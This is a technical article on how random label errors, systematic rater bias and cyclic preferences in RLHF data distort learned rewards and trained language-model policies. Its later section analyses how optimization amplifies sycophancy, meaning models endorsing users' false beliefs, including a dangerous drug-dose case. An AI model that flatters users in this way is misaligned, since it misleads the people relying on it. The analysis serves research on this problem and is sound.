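# Random Error, Systematic Bias and Intransitivity in Preference Data: What Each Does to a Learned Reward

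## How comparisons become a reward, and a reward becomes a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Developers use it where nobody can write down a rule for what makes a response good. A rater reads a prompt and two responses, and picks the better one. Many thousands of these picks make up the preference data. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each response a score that fits the picks, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the process into four stages: supervised fine-tuning, in which the language model learns to imitate example responses; preference data collection; reward modelling; and reinforcement learning.

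The picks are not fully reliable because raters make mistakes, share tastes that have little to do with quality, and sometimes disagree in patterns that no ranking can express. Researchers disagree about how much each of these matters for the finished language model, and their disagreement is about the arithmetic that converts picks into scores and scores into behaviour.

### From picks to scores

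Developers ask for comparisons because people find them easier than grades. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the method to deep neural networks by showing people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. For language models, people compare written responses instead. Some interfaces offer a graded scale, from "A much better" to "B much better", but Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that almost everyone reduces the answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

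The usual bridge from picks to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response y has a score r(y), and that only the difference between two scores affects the choice:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function σ turns the gap between two scores into the probability that the first option is preferred to the second. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to every score leaves the gaps, and so the probabilities, unchanged. Chess ratings similarly use the difference between two players' Elo points to calculate the chance that one beats the other.

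Fitting the model means finding the scores under which the recorded picks are most probable. In practice a neural network produces the scores, and training minimizes the sum, over all recorded pairs, of

log(1 + exp(−(r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected))))

where r̂ is the learned reward. Each pick pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down. The push is strong when the current scores made the pick look unlikely, and weak when they had already predicted it. The pushes balance once the predicted win rates match the recorded ones, which is how *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains the procedure. For a single pair with plenty of picks, the answer is simple: if one response wins a share p of the comparisons, the learned gap is ln(p / (1 − p)).

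Real data are much sparser than that. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) stress that raters see only a small fraction of the possible pairs, so the reward model has to generalize to responses, prompts and people outside the data. They also point out that the usual reading of the method assumes that raters are interchangeable and that their conflicts are noisy observations of one common truth, the true reward r*. Nobody observes r* directly, and whether it always exists is disputed.

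### From scores to a policy

A policy is the language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. There are two standard ways to move it towards high learned reward.

Best-of-N leaves the language model unchanged. The system draws N responses, scores each with r̂ and returns the highest-scoring one. Only the order of the scores matters, not the margin between them. With a larger N, the returned response tends to come from further into the top tail of the score distribution.

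KL-penalized training changes the language model itself. It looks for the policy π that maximizes

average r̂ under π − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the policy before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved: it is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y). The penalty is there because, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, a policy that maximizes learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

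This problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If we call the right-hand side π̂, the quantity to maximize rearranges to β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π̂). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π̂, so π̂ is the optimal policy. Practical algorithms only approximate this optimum. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the policy on the picks without a separate reward model, but its target is the same optimum.

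The weight β sets the optimization pressure. When β is very large, the policy stays where it started. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses among those the starting policy could produce. (Halpern and colleagues use β for the reciprocal, so a larger β in their formulas means more pressure.) The effect is exponential. If two responses start out equally likely and their learned scores differ by 1, the policy favours the higher-scoring one by 2.7 to 1 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.1. A small scoring error can therefore cause a large error in the policy's behaviour.

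### Three ways to produce misleading labels

The Bradley–Terry model gives the worse response some chance of winning, so not every pick of the worse response counts as an error here. With a true gap of 1, the worse response should win 27% of the time, and the frequency of these upsets is the only evidence of how large the gap is. If raters always chose the better response, we could tell from the labels which response was better, but not by how much.

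**Random error** comes on top of this chance variation. The rater misreads, or clicks the wrong button. In the simplest version, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use, every label flips with the same probability ε, whatever the two responses are. Writing Δ for the true gap r*(y) − r*(y′), this gives

P = ε + (1 − 2ε) · σ(Δ)

The difference between flips and ordinary chance variation shows up on easy pairs. At a true gap of 5, Bradley–Terry alone predicts upsets in 0.7% of comparisons. A flip rate of 20% raises that to just over 20%, and it never falls below 20% however wide the gap. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Half of all random answers are right by luck, so their assumption amounts to a flip rate of 5%. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated raters, likewise models the two mechanisms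 separately. The simulated rater first makes a probabilistic choice and then, with a separate probability, flips it.

**Systematic bias** is a consistent tilt towards responses with some feature, such as length, neat formatting or agreement with the user, beyond what the true reward gives that feature. If b(y) is the extra credit that response y gets,

P = σ(Δ + b(y) − b(y′))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with r* + b replacing r*. With enough data, the learned reward converges on r* + b and matches the label probabilities perfectly, so you can't detect the bias from the quality of the fit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same scale. It takes pairs in which one response endorses a user's false belief and the other corrects it, converts the endorsing response's win rate p in each pair into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and averages the results.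 A positive average means that raters favor agreement over correction on balance, even after any credit they give for accuracy.

Preferences are **intransitive** when raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No score can represent these preferences, because it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Intransitivity can arise even when no rater is careless or confused. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from voting theory in which a third of the raters rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, yet two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

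Context-dependent preferences create the same problem as cycles. Lambert notes that preferences can drift during labelling, depend on how the comparison is framed, and become intransitive when the choice is complex. The reward model usually receives only a prompt and one response. If the preference also depends on who is judging or on which alternative the response is compared with, the model has no single number to learn for that prompt and response.

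### The same pair under each error

The table shows what happens at each stage of the pipeline to two responses whose true rewards differ by 1. It assumes that the starting policy is equally likely to produce either response and that there are enough labels to determine their win rate exactly. The three cases are clean labels, a 20% flip rate, and a bias of 1.5 towards the worse response.

| Labels | Better response wins | Learned gap | Policy's share for the better response, β = 1 | The same, β = 0.1 |
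|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 73% | 1.00 | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 20% flips | 64% | 0.57 | 64% | 99.7% |
| Bias of 1.5 | 38% | −0.50 | 38% | 0.7% |

The random flips shrink the learned reward gap by almost half, so at β = 1 the policy is noticeably less likely to produce the better response. But the better response still gets the higher reward, so a slightly lower β, which optimizes harder, makes up the difference. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the rewards, so the flips don't affect it. The bias reverses that order, so optimizing harder makes the policy worse. At β = 0.1, it produces the worse response more than 99% of the time.

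More data also helps under flips but hurts under the bias. With 11 comparisons of this pair, a majority favours the better response about 83% of the time under flips and about 20% under the bias. With 101 comparisons, the figures are above 99% and below 1%. Extra labels reduce chance variation in both cases, but under the bias, chance variation was the only reason the majority sometimes favoured the better response.

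Suppose three responses, the fewest that can form a cycle, are compared equally often, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 70% of comparisons. Each response wins 70% of the time against one rival and 30% against the other, so it wins 50% overall, and the best-fitting scores are all equal. The reward model therefore predicts 50% for every pair, although raters have a clear preference in each. Because the scores are equal, KL-penalized training leaves the three responses in their starting proportions.

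This tie depends on raters comparing each pair equally often. If they compare A with B more often than the other pairs, A's wins over B count for more, and the fit ranks A first, C second and B last. Two of the three preferences implied by that ranking, A over C and C over B, are the opposite of what most raters chose.

### How often raters agree

In recent data, human judges agree well above chance but still often disagree. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Fleiss' κ, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.43 overall, ranging from 0.35 for the arts to 0.50 for law and regulation. The comparisons were hard by design, because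 the team had filtered out the weaker reports and kept the two best for each query.

*SocialArena* (2026) had three annotators choose among four labels. All three agreed 39% of the time (random guessing would give 6%), and all three differed 8% of the time (random guessing would give 38%). Three doctoral students labelling Chinese response pairs for *TaP* (2025) agreed nearly 80% of the time. Language models given the same task agreed with one another more than 90% of the time.

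People do not fully agree with themselves either. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same side in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called one response "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, and the remaining 32% presumably includes changes to "about the same" as well as reversals. Still, the result suggests that a good part of the disagreement in preference data would remain if one person did all the labelling.

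Researchers often read such figures as error rates. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, call 20–40% of the pairs used in training "noisy", meaning only that the label differs from some reference judgement, such as an expert's. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran an automatic tool for finding suspect labels on five common datasets and estimated noise rates from 1.4% to 47.8%. They group fatigue, inattention and subjective bias together as sources of the noise.

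The worked example shows why an agreement rate cannot separate random error, bias and intransitivity. If a share p of raters favours one response, two raters picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². For the pair above, that is 61% with clean labels, 54% with the flips and 53% with the bias. In the 70% cycle, it is 58%. Someone who measured 53 or 54% agreement could not tell whether the learned order was right or backwards.

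The experts' 71.4% agreement is just as ambiguous. It would result if every pair had a favourite with 83% support, which could come from a true gap of about 1.6 with no errors, a 17% flip rate on otherwise obvious pairs, or a cycle of 83% majorities. High agreement doesn't prove accuracy either. With a true gap of 1 and a shared bias of 4 towards the worse response, raters agree 91% of the time and are nearly always wrong. The language models' agreement of over 90% could reflect good judgement or shared habits.

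### Three views, and where they divide

One view is that label error is mostly random and averages out. Randomly flipped labels shrink the gaps between learned scores but keep the responses in the same order, so the remedy is more data or a loss function corrected for the flip rate. A second view is that the damage comes from bias, which the reward model learns as readily as it learns quality and which optimization then amplifies. A third view, from voting theory, is that the first two wrongly assume there is always a true reward to recover. On this view, there is none when preferences cycle or depend on context, and fitting a reward amounts to applying a voting rule that nobody chose. That rule in effect scores each response by its average win rate (its Borda score), so it can pass over a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every rival head to head.

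The arithmetic behind each view is correct, so the disagreement is about what happens outside the idealized case. The averaging argument assumes enough labels to estimate every win rate accurately, but a real reward model is a large network fitted to pairs that raters may have judged only once, and it is unclear whether flips stay harmless there. Optimization favors the highest-scoring responses, which are not typical, so it matters which responses a flawed reward scores highest. Cycles in the data may reflect real preferences or result from flips. It is also unclear whether anyone can tell the three errors apart from the labels alone, and whether correcting one makes another worse, as when a majority vote among raters removes their slips but entrenches their shared tastes.

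## The case that random error averages out

The argument starts from the formula for random flips. If a share p of clean labels would favour response A over response B, and each label flips with probability ε, the recorded share is

p̃ = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Subtracting one half from each side gives

p̃ − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2)

Random flips multiply the majority's lead by 1 − 2ε, which shrinks the lead but can't reverse it while the flip rate ε is below one half. At a flip rate of 40%, a 73% majority becomes 55%, and at 50% the labels are purely random.

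A smaller lead takes more data to detect. For a close pair, the share observed in n labels typically differs from p̃ by about 1/(2√n). A flip rate of 20% cuts the lead to 60% of its size, so this sampling error must shrink to 60% as well, which takes 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many labels. In general the multiple is 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. Easier pairs have a somewhat higher multiple, because flips also make their labels more variable. The multiple is 3.3 for a pair with a true gap of 1 and 20% flips, though such a pair needs fewer labels to begin with.

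Raters often judge each pair only once, so errors have to average out across pairs, through a model that scores all of them with the same parameters. Learning the reward then becomes a classification problem in which each pair is an item, its label records which response won, and the model's prediction is the sign of the difference between the two responses' learned rewards. Theorists have studied classification with randomly flipped labels since the 1980s, and their results can help support the case that random error averages out.

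### Losses that ignore flips

Let m be the learned gap in favour of the response that the clean label picks, and let ℓ(m) be the loss. A flipped label costs ℓ(−m) instead, so the average cost is

(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(m) + ε[ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m)]

Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, observed that flips are harmless if the bracket is a constant. The noisy loss is then the clean loss scaled down, plus a constant, so the same model minimizes both. This holds for models of any complexity, and ε need not be known. Losses with this property are called symmetric. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^m), is one example, because its bracket always equals 1.

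The Bradley–Terry loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), is not symmetric. Its bracket is 1.4 at a gap of 0 and 5.0 at a gap of 5. To see what flips do to it, split it in two:

ℓ(m) = −m/2 + [ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m)]/2

The first term pulls the gap in the direction of the label, while the second penalizes large gaps in either direction, regardless of the label. Flips weaken the first term by the factor 1 − 2ε but don't change the second, so the learned gap is closer to zero.

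Training on the first term alone would give a symmetric loss called the unhinged loss. According to Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, it is essentially the only convex symmetric loss. Convex losses are easy to minimize because every local minimum is also a global one. But without the penalty, training could widen the gap without limit.

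The other symmetric losses have a similar problem. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) shows that minimizing a symmetric loss recovers which label is more likely but not how likely it is, so a response that wins 51% of the time is treated the same as one that wins 99% of the time. That is fine for a classifier, but a reward model is supposed to learn how much better one response is than another.

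### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, keep the original loss and undo the flips on average. They look for a replacement loss ℓ̃ whose average over flips equals the clean loss, for either sign of the gap:

(1 − ε)ℓ̃(m) + εℓ̃(−m) = ℓ(m)

(1 − ε)ℓ̃(−m) + εℓ̃(m) = ℓ(−m)

Multiply the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtract. The ℓ̃(−m) terms cancel, and since (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, this leaves

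ℓ̃(m) = [(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

For the Bradley–Terry loss, ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, so the corrected loss is ℓ(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε). At a flip rate of 20%, this is the ordinary loss minus m/3. The extra term exactly offsets the effect of the flips on the expected loss, and the corrected loss stays convex. Natarajan and colleagues also bound the trained model's error. The part of their bound that depends on the training method grows as 1/(1 − 2ε) and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so the flips increase the number of labels needed by the same factor as before. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan later applied the same correction to DPO.

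The correction requires the flip rate, which *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) identifies as the bottleneck in practice. Natarajan and colleagues suggest tuning it on held-out data. Guessing too high is dangerous. Suppose a response would win 95% of comparisons if no labels were flipped. With a true flip rate of 10%, it will win 86% of the recorded comparisons. But an assumed rate of 20% implies that no response can win more than 80%, so the corrected loss pushes the gap between the two responses' rewards towards infinity.

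The corrected loss also makes flexible models fit flipped labels harder. Under the ordinary loss, each label's gradient with respect to the reward difference shrinks as the model comes to agree with the label. Under the corrected loss with ε = 0.2, the size of this gradient never falls below one third, even when the label is wrong. These gradients cancel when many labels affect the same parameters, but not when a network can fit each pair separately.

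### When raters err more on some pairs than others

Real raters don't slip at a constant rate. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, let the flip rate be any function f(x) of the item x, which here is a prompt with two responses. The algebra goes through pair by pair:

p̃(x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2f(x)) · (p(x) − 1/2)

If f(x) is below one half for every pair, every majority stays on its own side, and the best possible classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the clean ones. Menon and colleagues extend this to imperfect classifiers. Define a classifier's regret as its error rate minus the lowest achievable error rate. Then

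clean regret ≤ noisy regret / (1 − 2f_max)

where f_max is the highest flip rate on any pair. A method that learns to predict the noisy labels as well as possible therefore also learns to predict the clean ones, without any information about f. The guarantee weakens if raters are close to guessing on some pairs: with f_max at 45%, the clean regret could be ten times the noisy regret. A second version of the bound depends less on the worst case when such pairs are rare.

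For raters, the theorem has two conditions. First, on every pair, a label must be more likely to stay than to flip. This condition fails if a fluent but false answer fools 60% of the people who would otherwise have rejected it. Second, flips must be equally likely in both directions. Suppose 60% of clean labels favour the shorter of two responses, and raters wrongly flip 30% of those labels to the longer response but only 5% of the remaining labels to the shorter one. The shorter response then wins 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 44%, of the recorded comparisons, so the majority now favours the longer one even though both flip rates are well below one half. Errors that favour one direction are systematic bias, which the theorem does not cover.

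Even when both conditions hold, random flips leave only the 50% cutoff unchanged. Suppose a developer wants to keep only the pairs on which at least 80% of clean labels agree. The matching cutoff in the noisy labels is 74% where raters flip 10% of the time and 62% where they flip 30%, so no single cutoff works for both.

Flips can also change the ranking of pairs from closest call to clearest win. A response that would win 90% of comparisons without flips wins only 66% of recorded comparisons if 30% are flipped. One that would win 75% wins 72.5% if 5% are flipped, so it looks like the clearer win. Menon and colleagues prove that the ranking stays the same if flips are most common on close calls and become rarer as the clean preference gets stronger. If the two directions have different flip rates, the difference between them must also follow a consistent trend. They consider this a reasonable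 model of human annotators, who make more mistakes on harder items.

It seems reasonable to assume that slips of attention cause errors mostly on close calls, but a pair can be hard to judge even when one response is much better. If one of two long proofs contains a fatal error on page three, the true gap in quality is large, yet most raters will be guessing. Noise is then highest on some of the pairs where a clear signal matters most for the reward model.

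### Guarantees for preference optimization

These theorems concern classifiers in general. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) bound the share of new pairs that a language model puts in the wrong order after training directly on preferences. Their bound covers DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss, respectively. They consider two kinds of noise. In mislabelled data, each label flips with probability ε. In uncertain data, the better response wins with probability σ(Δ/ω), where Δ is the true gap between the two responses. Setting ω = 1 gives the Bradley–Terry model, and larger values bring the labels closer to coin tosses.

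With N labels and representations of dimension d inside the model, they show that with high probability this share is at most

c · exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

where c is a constant and γ measures how tightly similar examples cluster in the model's representation. The flip rate does not appear in the formula. It only has to stay below one half by a margin of order ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N). Rearranged, this means that N must grow at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithms, which is the familiar price again. For uncertain data, they convert ω into an equivalent flip rate and get nearly the same result.

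The assumptions are strong. The examples must form two clusters on a sphere, one where the first of two fixed answers is right and one where the second is. The clusters must be far enough apart, and training must stop while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value, which leaves little room to memorize flipped labels. Im and Li checked the geometry on Llama-3.1-8B, using short statements that express a persona, and found that the representations clustered tightly. It is less clear whether long, open-ended responses cluster this way, and the guarantee depends heavily on it. At d = 512, the exponential factor is below 10⁻¹⁴ for γ = 1, but 0.47 for γ = 1/8, which guarantees almost nothing. Consistent with this, accuracy in Im and Li's tests survived higher flip rates when the clusters were further apart.

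The bound also covers only whether each pair is in the right order, so a model that ordered every pair correctly but shrank every gap to a tenth of its proper size would have zero error.

### When the model is too simple

The results for ordinary losses mostly assume a model flexible enough to represent the noisy win rates. *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2009) shows how badly learning can fail without that flexibility. It studies boosting, which builds a classifier from a weighted sum of simple rules. For any flip rate between zero and one half, and any loss in a broad convex family, it constructs a dataset of four examples that the method classifies perfectly when trained without flips but gets half wrong when trained with them. More data doesn't help, because the failure occurs even when the method is trained on the exact noisy distribution.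 Stopping early or limiting the weights doesn't prevent it in general. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) lists the logistic loss, which is the Bradley–Terry loss, as a member of this family.

Their construction applies directly to preferences. Suppose a reward model scores responses by a weighted sum of two features, accuracy and length, and the better response is always the more accurate one. The table gives the better response's lead on each feature in four pairs. The last two columns give the reward gaps learned when raters flip 20% of labels, first by the weighted sum and then by a model that can fit each pair freely.

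| Pair | Lead in accuracy | Lead in length | Gap, weighted sum | Gap, flexible model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.49 | 1.39 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.11 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 1.39 |

The weighted sum puts pairs 2 and 3 in the wrong order. With clean labels, the weight on accuracy could grow without limit, and the model would order all four pairs correctly. With flipped labels, a large weight increases the loss, because one label in five on pair 1 contradicts it. The best fit keeps the weight at about 1.5, so the small accuracy leads in the other pairs add very little to the reward. Putting weight on length improves the fit on pair 4 by more than it worsens the fit on pairs 2 and 3, and the fitted model gives length 4.5 times the weight of accuracy. Random error has produced a systematic bias here, since no rater had any preference for length.

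Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, traced the failure to the weighted sum. They showed that with the same kinds of loss and the same data, boosting reaches the best possible predictor at any flip rate below one half if it builds decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers instead. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, argued similarly that certain deep networks, trained suitably on flipped labels, converge on the probabilities of those flipped labels as data grow. Uniform flips leave the more likely label more likely, so the networks also converge on the best classifier for clean labels, with no correction for flips. The result does not specify how much data this takes, and it requires equal flip rates for the two labels. By the formula they cite, flip rates of 10% and 30% double the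 error rate. In preference data, the flip rates could differ if raters favour whichever response they see first, and showing the responses in random order would make the rates equal.

Modern reward models are large networks that aren't limited to two features, so they avoid part of the problem Long and Servedio identified. But a network of any size still gives each response a single score, and the gap between two responses has to equal the difference between their scores. Random flips produce win rates that violate this constraint.

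### Order without size

With plenty of labels on a pair, the learned gap is ln(p̃/(1 − p̃)). The table shows how flipping 20% of the labels distorts this gap, and how that affects a KL-penalized policy that starts out equally likely to produce either response. The last three columns give the policy's odds of producing the better response rather than the worse one.

| True gap | Learned gap | Odds from true reward, β = 1 | Odds from learned reward, β = 1 | Odds from learned reward, β = 0.57 |
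|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 20 | 3.4 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 1.32 | 55 | 3.7 | 10 |

Large gaps shrink more than small ones, and no learned gap can exceed ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Lowering β to 0.57 corrects the first row but not the others. No single β corrects them all, because the distortion is nonlinear and changing β rescales every gap by the same factor.

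The learned gaps also aren't additive. If A is truly 1 better than B, and B is 2 better than C, the separate comparisons imply that A leads C by 0.57 + 0.99 = 1.56, but a direct comparison of A with C gives 1.22. No single set of rewards can match all three gaps, so the learned rewards are a compromise that depends on which pairs raters compared.

This can even reverse the order of two responses. Suppose raters compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D, and the first response in each pair is truly better by 4, 2 and 1 respectively. A is then 4 above D and B is 3 above D, but the reward model learns gaps of 1.32 and 1.56, and so ranks B first. More labels on the same three pairs only make this wrong ranking more certain. The error disappears if raters compare all pairs equally often, because the fitted scores then rank responses by their average win rates, and flips shrink all of those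 rates towards one half by the same factor. In practice, as Halpern and colleagues stress, raters see a small fraction of the possible pairs, so random flips can also make best-of-N choose a worse response, even though it uses only the order of the scores.

Training also trades off some prompts against others, since a change to the language model's parameters may improve some answers and worsen others. Suppose a change improves the tone of three answers by 1 each and makes a fourth answer, about drug dosages, worse by 4. The true reward falls by 1 in total. The learned reward shrinks each gap of 1 to 0.57 and the gap of 4 to 1.32, so it rises by 3 × 0.57 − 1.32 = 0.39, and training on it favours the change. This happens even though uniform flips are equally likely in comparisons about tone and about safety, because they shrink large gaps by a greater proportion than small ones.

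A developer who knows the flip rate can fix this by using the corrected loss, or by having the model predict ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(gap) instead of σ(gap), as Christiano and colleagues did. With enough labels, the learned gaps then return to their true sizes and add up again.

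## The case that systematic bias is learned as reward and then amplified

Correcting the loss for random flips does not remove systematic bias. Raters who give each response y extra credit b(y) produce the same win rates as unbiased raters would if the true reward were r* + b, so nothing in the comparisons distinguishes the two cases.

With unlimited data, the reward model learns r* + b. For a pair with recorded win rate P and predicted win rate Q, the average Bradley–Terry loss is the entropy of P plus the KL divergence from P to Q. The entropy doesn't depend on the reward model, and the divergence is zero only when Q equals P. The reward r* + b makes Q equal P on every pair, so it minimizes the loss. Any other reward that minimizes the loss has the same difference between the two responses in each pair.

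More labels only reduce the uncertainty around the wrong value. In the earlier example with a bias of 1.5, the learned gap of −0.50 has a standard error of about 0.21 after 100 labels and 0.02 after 10,000.

The same problem arises when raters score responses instead of comparing them. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* that if a rating is the true reward plus a bias with an unknown non-zero mean, nobody can recover the true reward exactly, and a large enough bias can make a worse option look best. Comparisons remove one kind of bias, since a rater who marks everything two points too high adds the same amount to both responses. They don't remove a bias toward longer responses or ones that agree with the rater, because the two responses usually differ in length or agreement.

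Ji and colleagues consider this additive model too pessimistic. They argue that a biased rater should still recognize the best option on average, and they assume a bias that distorts the size of rewards but keeps their order, as squaring numbers between 0 and 1 does. Under that assumption, one can identify the best option with enough data. But the assumption rules out the case in dispute, in which raters consistently prefer a flattering wrong answer to a blunt right one.

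### How optimization changes the rate of a behaviour

A learned bias matters because the policy may then show more of the favoured feature than it did before training. Shapira and colleagues derive when this happens and by how much. Their main example is sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. (They use β for an inverse temperature, the reciprocal of β here, so the formulas below are converted.)

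Let g(y) be 1 if a response agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Write E₀ for an average over the starting policy's responses. The optimal KL-penalized policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r̂/β) and rescales, so its rate of agreement is

E₀[g · exp(r̂/β)] / Z, where Z = E₀[exp(r̂/β)]

Subtracting the starting rate E₀[g] leaves

change in rate = Cov₀(g, exp(r̂/β)) / Z

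Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average weight exp(r̂/β) than correcting ones. If q is the starting rate, and M₁ and M₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting responses, the result is easiest to read as odds:

new odds of agreement = q/(1 − q) × M₁/M₀

The table applies this to a learned reward that scores every agreeing response 1 higher than every correcting one.

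| Starting rate of agreement | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 76% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 99.6% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Amplification needs variation in the starting policy. Shapira and colleagues note that the change in the rate is proportional to q(1 − q), so a model that almost always corrects the user has almost nothing to amplify. As the second row shows, this holds only under moderate optimization pressure. If β is low enough, even a rare behaviour becomes dominant, and only a behaviour that the starting policy never produces stays absent.

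Under weak pressure, exp(r̂/β) is close to 1 + r̂/β, and the formula simplifies to

change in rate ≈ q(1 − q) × (mean reward gap) / β

The mean reward gap is the average learned reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting ones. With a starting rate of 30%, a gap of 1 and β = 10, the approximation gives an increase of 2.1 percentage points, which matches the exact answer.

Under stronger pressure, a few very high scores can dominate M₁ or M₀, and the mean gap may then predict the wrong direction. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and 5% score 5. The mean gap is 0.75 in favour of agreement. Starting from 30%, agreement rises to 32.5% at β = 5 but falls to 12% at β = 1, because the few corrections that score 5 then dominate M₀.

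Best-of-N follows a similar rule based on ranks. Let U(y) be the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than y. If one draw is y, best-of-N returns it when the other N − 1 draws all score no higher, which has probability U(y)^(N−1). Any of the N draws could be the one, so, ignoring ties, best-of-N multiplies y's starting probability by N · U(y)^(N−1). This gives

change in rate = N · Cov₀(g, U^(N−1))

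This formula describes best-of-N sampling exactly, whereas real training only approximates the KL-penalized optimum. If 30% of all responses agree with the user, but 50% of the top-scoring tenth do, best-of-N raises agreement to 35% at N = 4, 46% at N = 16 and 50% at N = 64.

### From raters' choices to the reward gap

The mean reward gap comes from the raters. Shapira and colleagues measure raters' tilt towards agreement using mixed pairs, each with one agreeing and one correcting response. Their mixed-pair bias statistic is the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response. If the Bradley–Terry model fits, the mean reward gap equals this statistic. If the statistic is positive, weak optimization increases sycophancy.

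An average of log-odds can have a different sign from what the win rates suggest. Suppose raters favour agreement 60% of the time on nine tenths of the mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time on the rest. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons. But the log-odds are 0.41 at 60% and −4.60 at 1%, so the average is

0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60) ≈ −0.09

The learned reward therefore slightly favours correction on average. A few crushing defeats outweigh many narrow wins.

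This protects the policy less than it seems to, because the outcome under stronger pressure depends on which responses cause the defeats. Suppose one agreeing response in ten is awful, perhaps because it endorses a dangerous drug dose, and the other nine are slightly more popular than any correction. Training removes the awful responses and then favours the rest. Agreement rises from 30% to 37% at β = 1 and to 96% at β = 0.1. It falls only when β is above about 10, by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Suppose instead that one correction in ten is outstanding and beats every agreeing response 99% of the time. The win rates and the average log-odds are the same as before, but agreement falls from 30% to 4% at β = 1.

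The learned reward can also differ from the raters' average preference when no set of scores fits all their preferences. Shapira and colleagues construct four responses for which the average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32 while the best-fitting rewards favour correction by 0.07. Their example contains a cycle in which an agreeing response beats one correction 98% of the time, that correction beats a second correction 94% of the time, and the second correction beats the agreeing response 64% of the time. The 98% win contributes heavily to the average log-odds, but the fitted scores can't reproduce it without contradicting the other two results.

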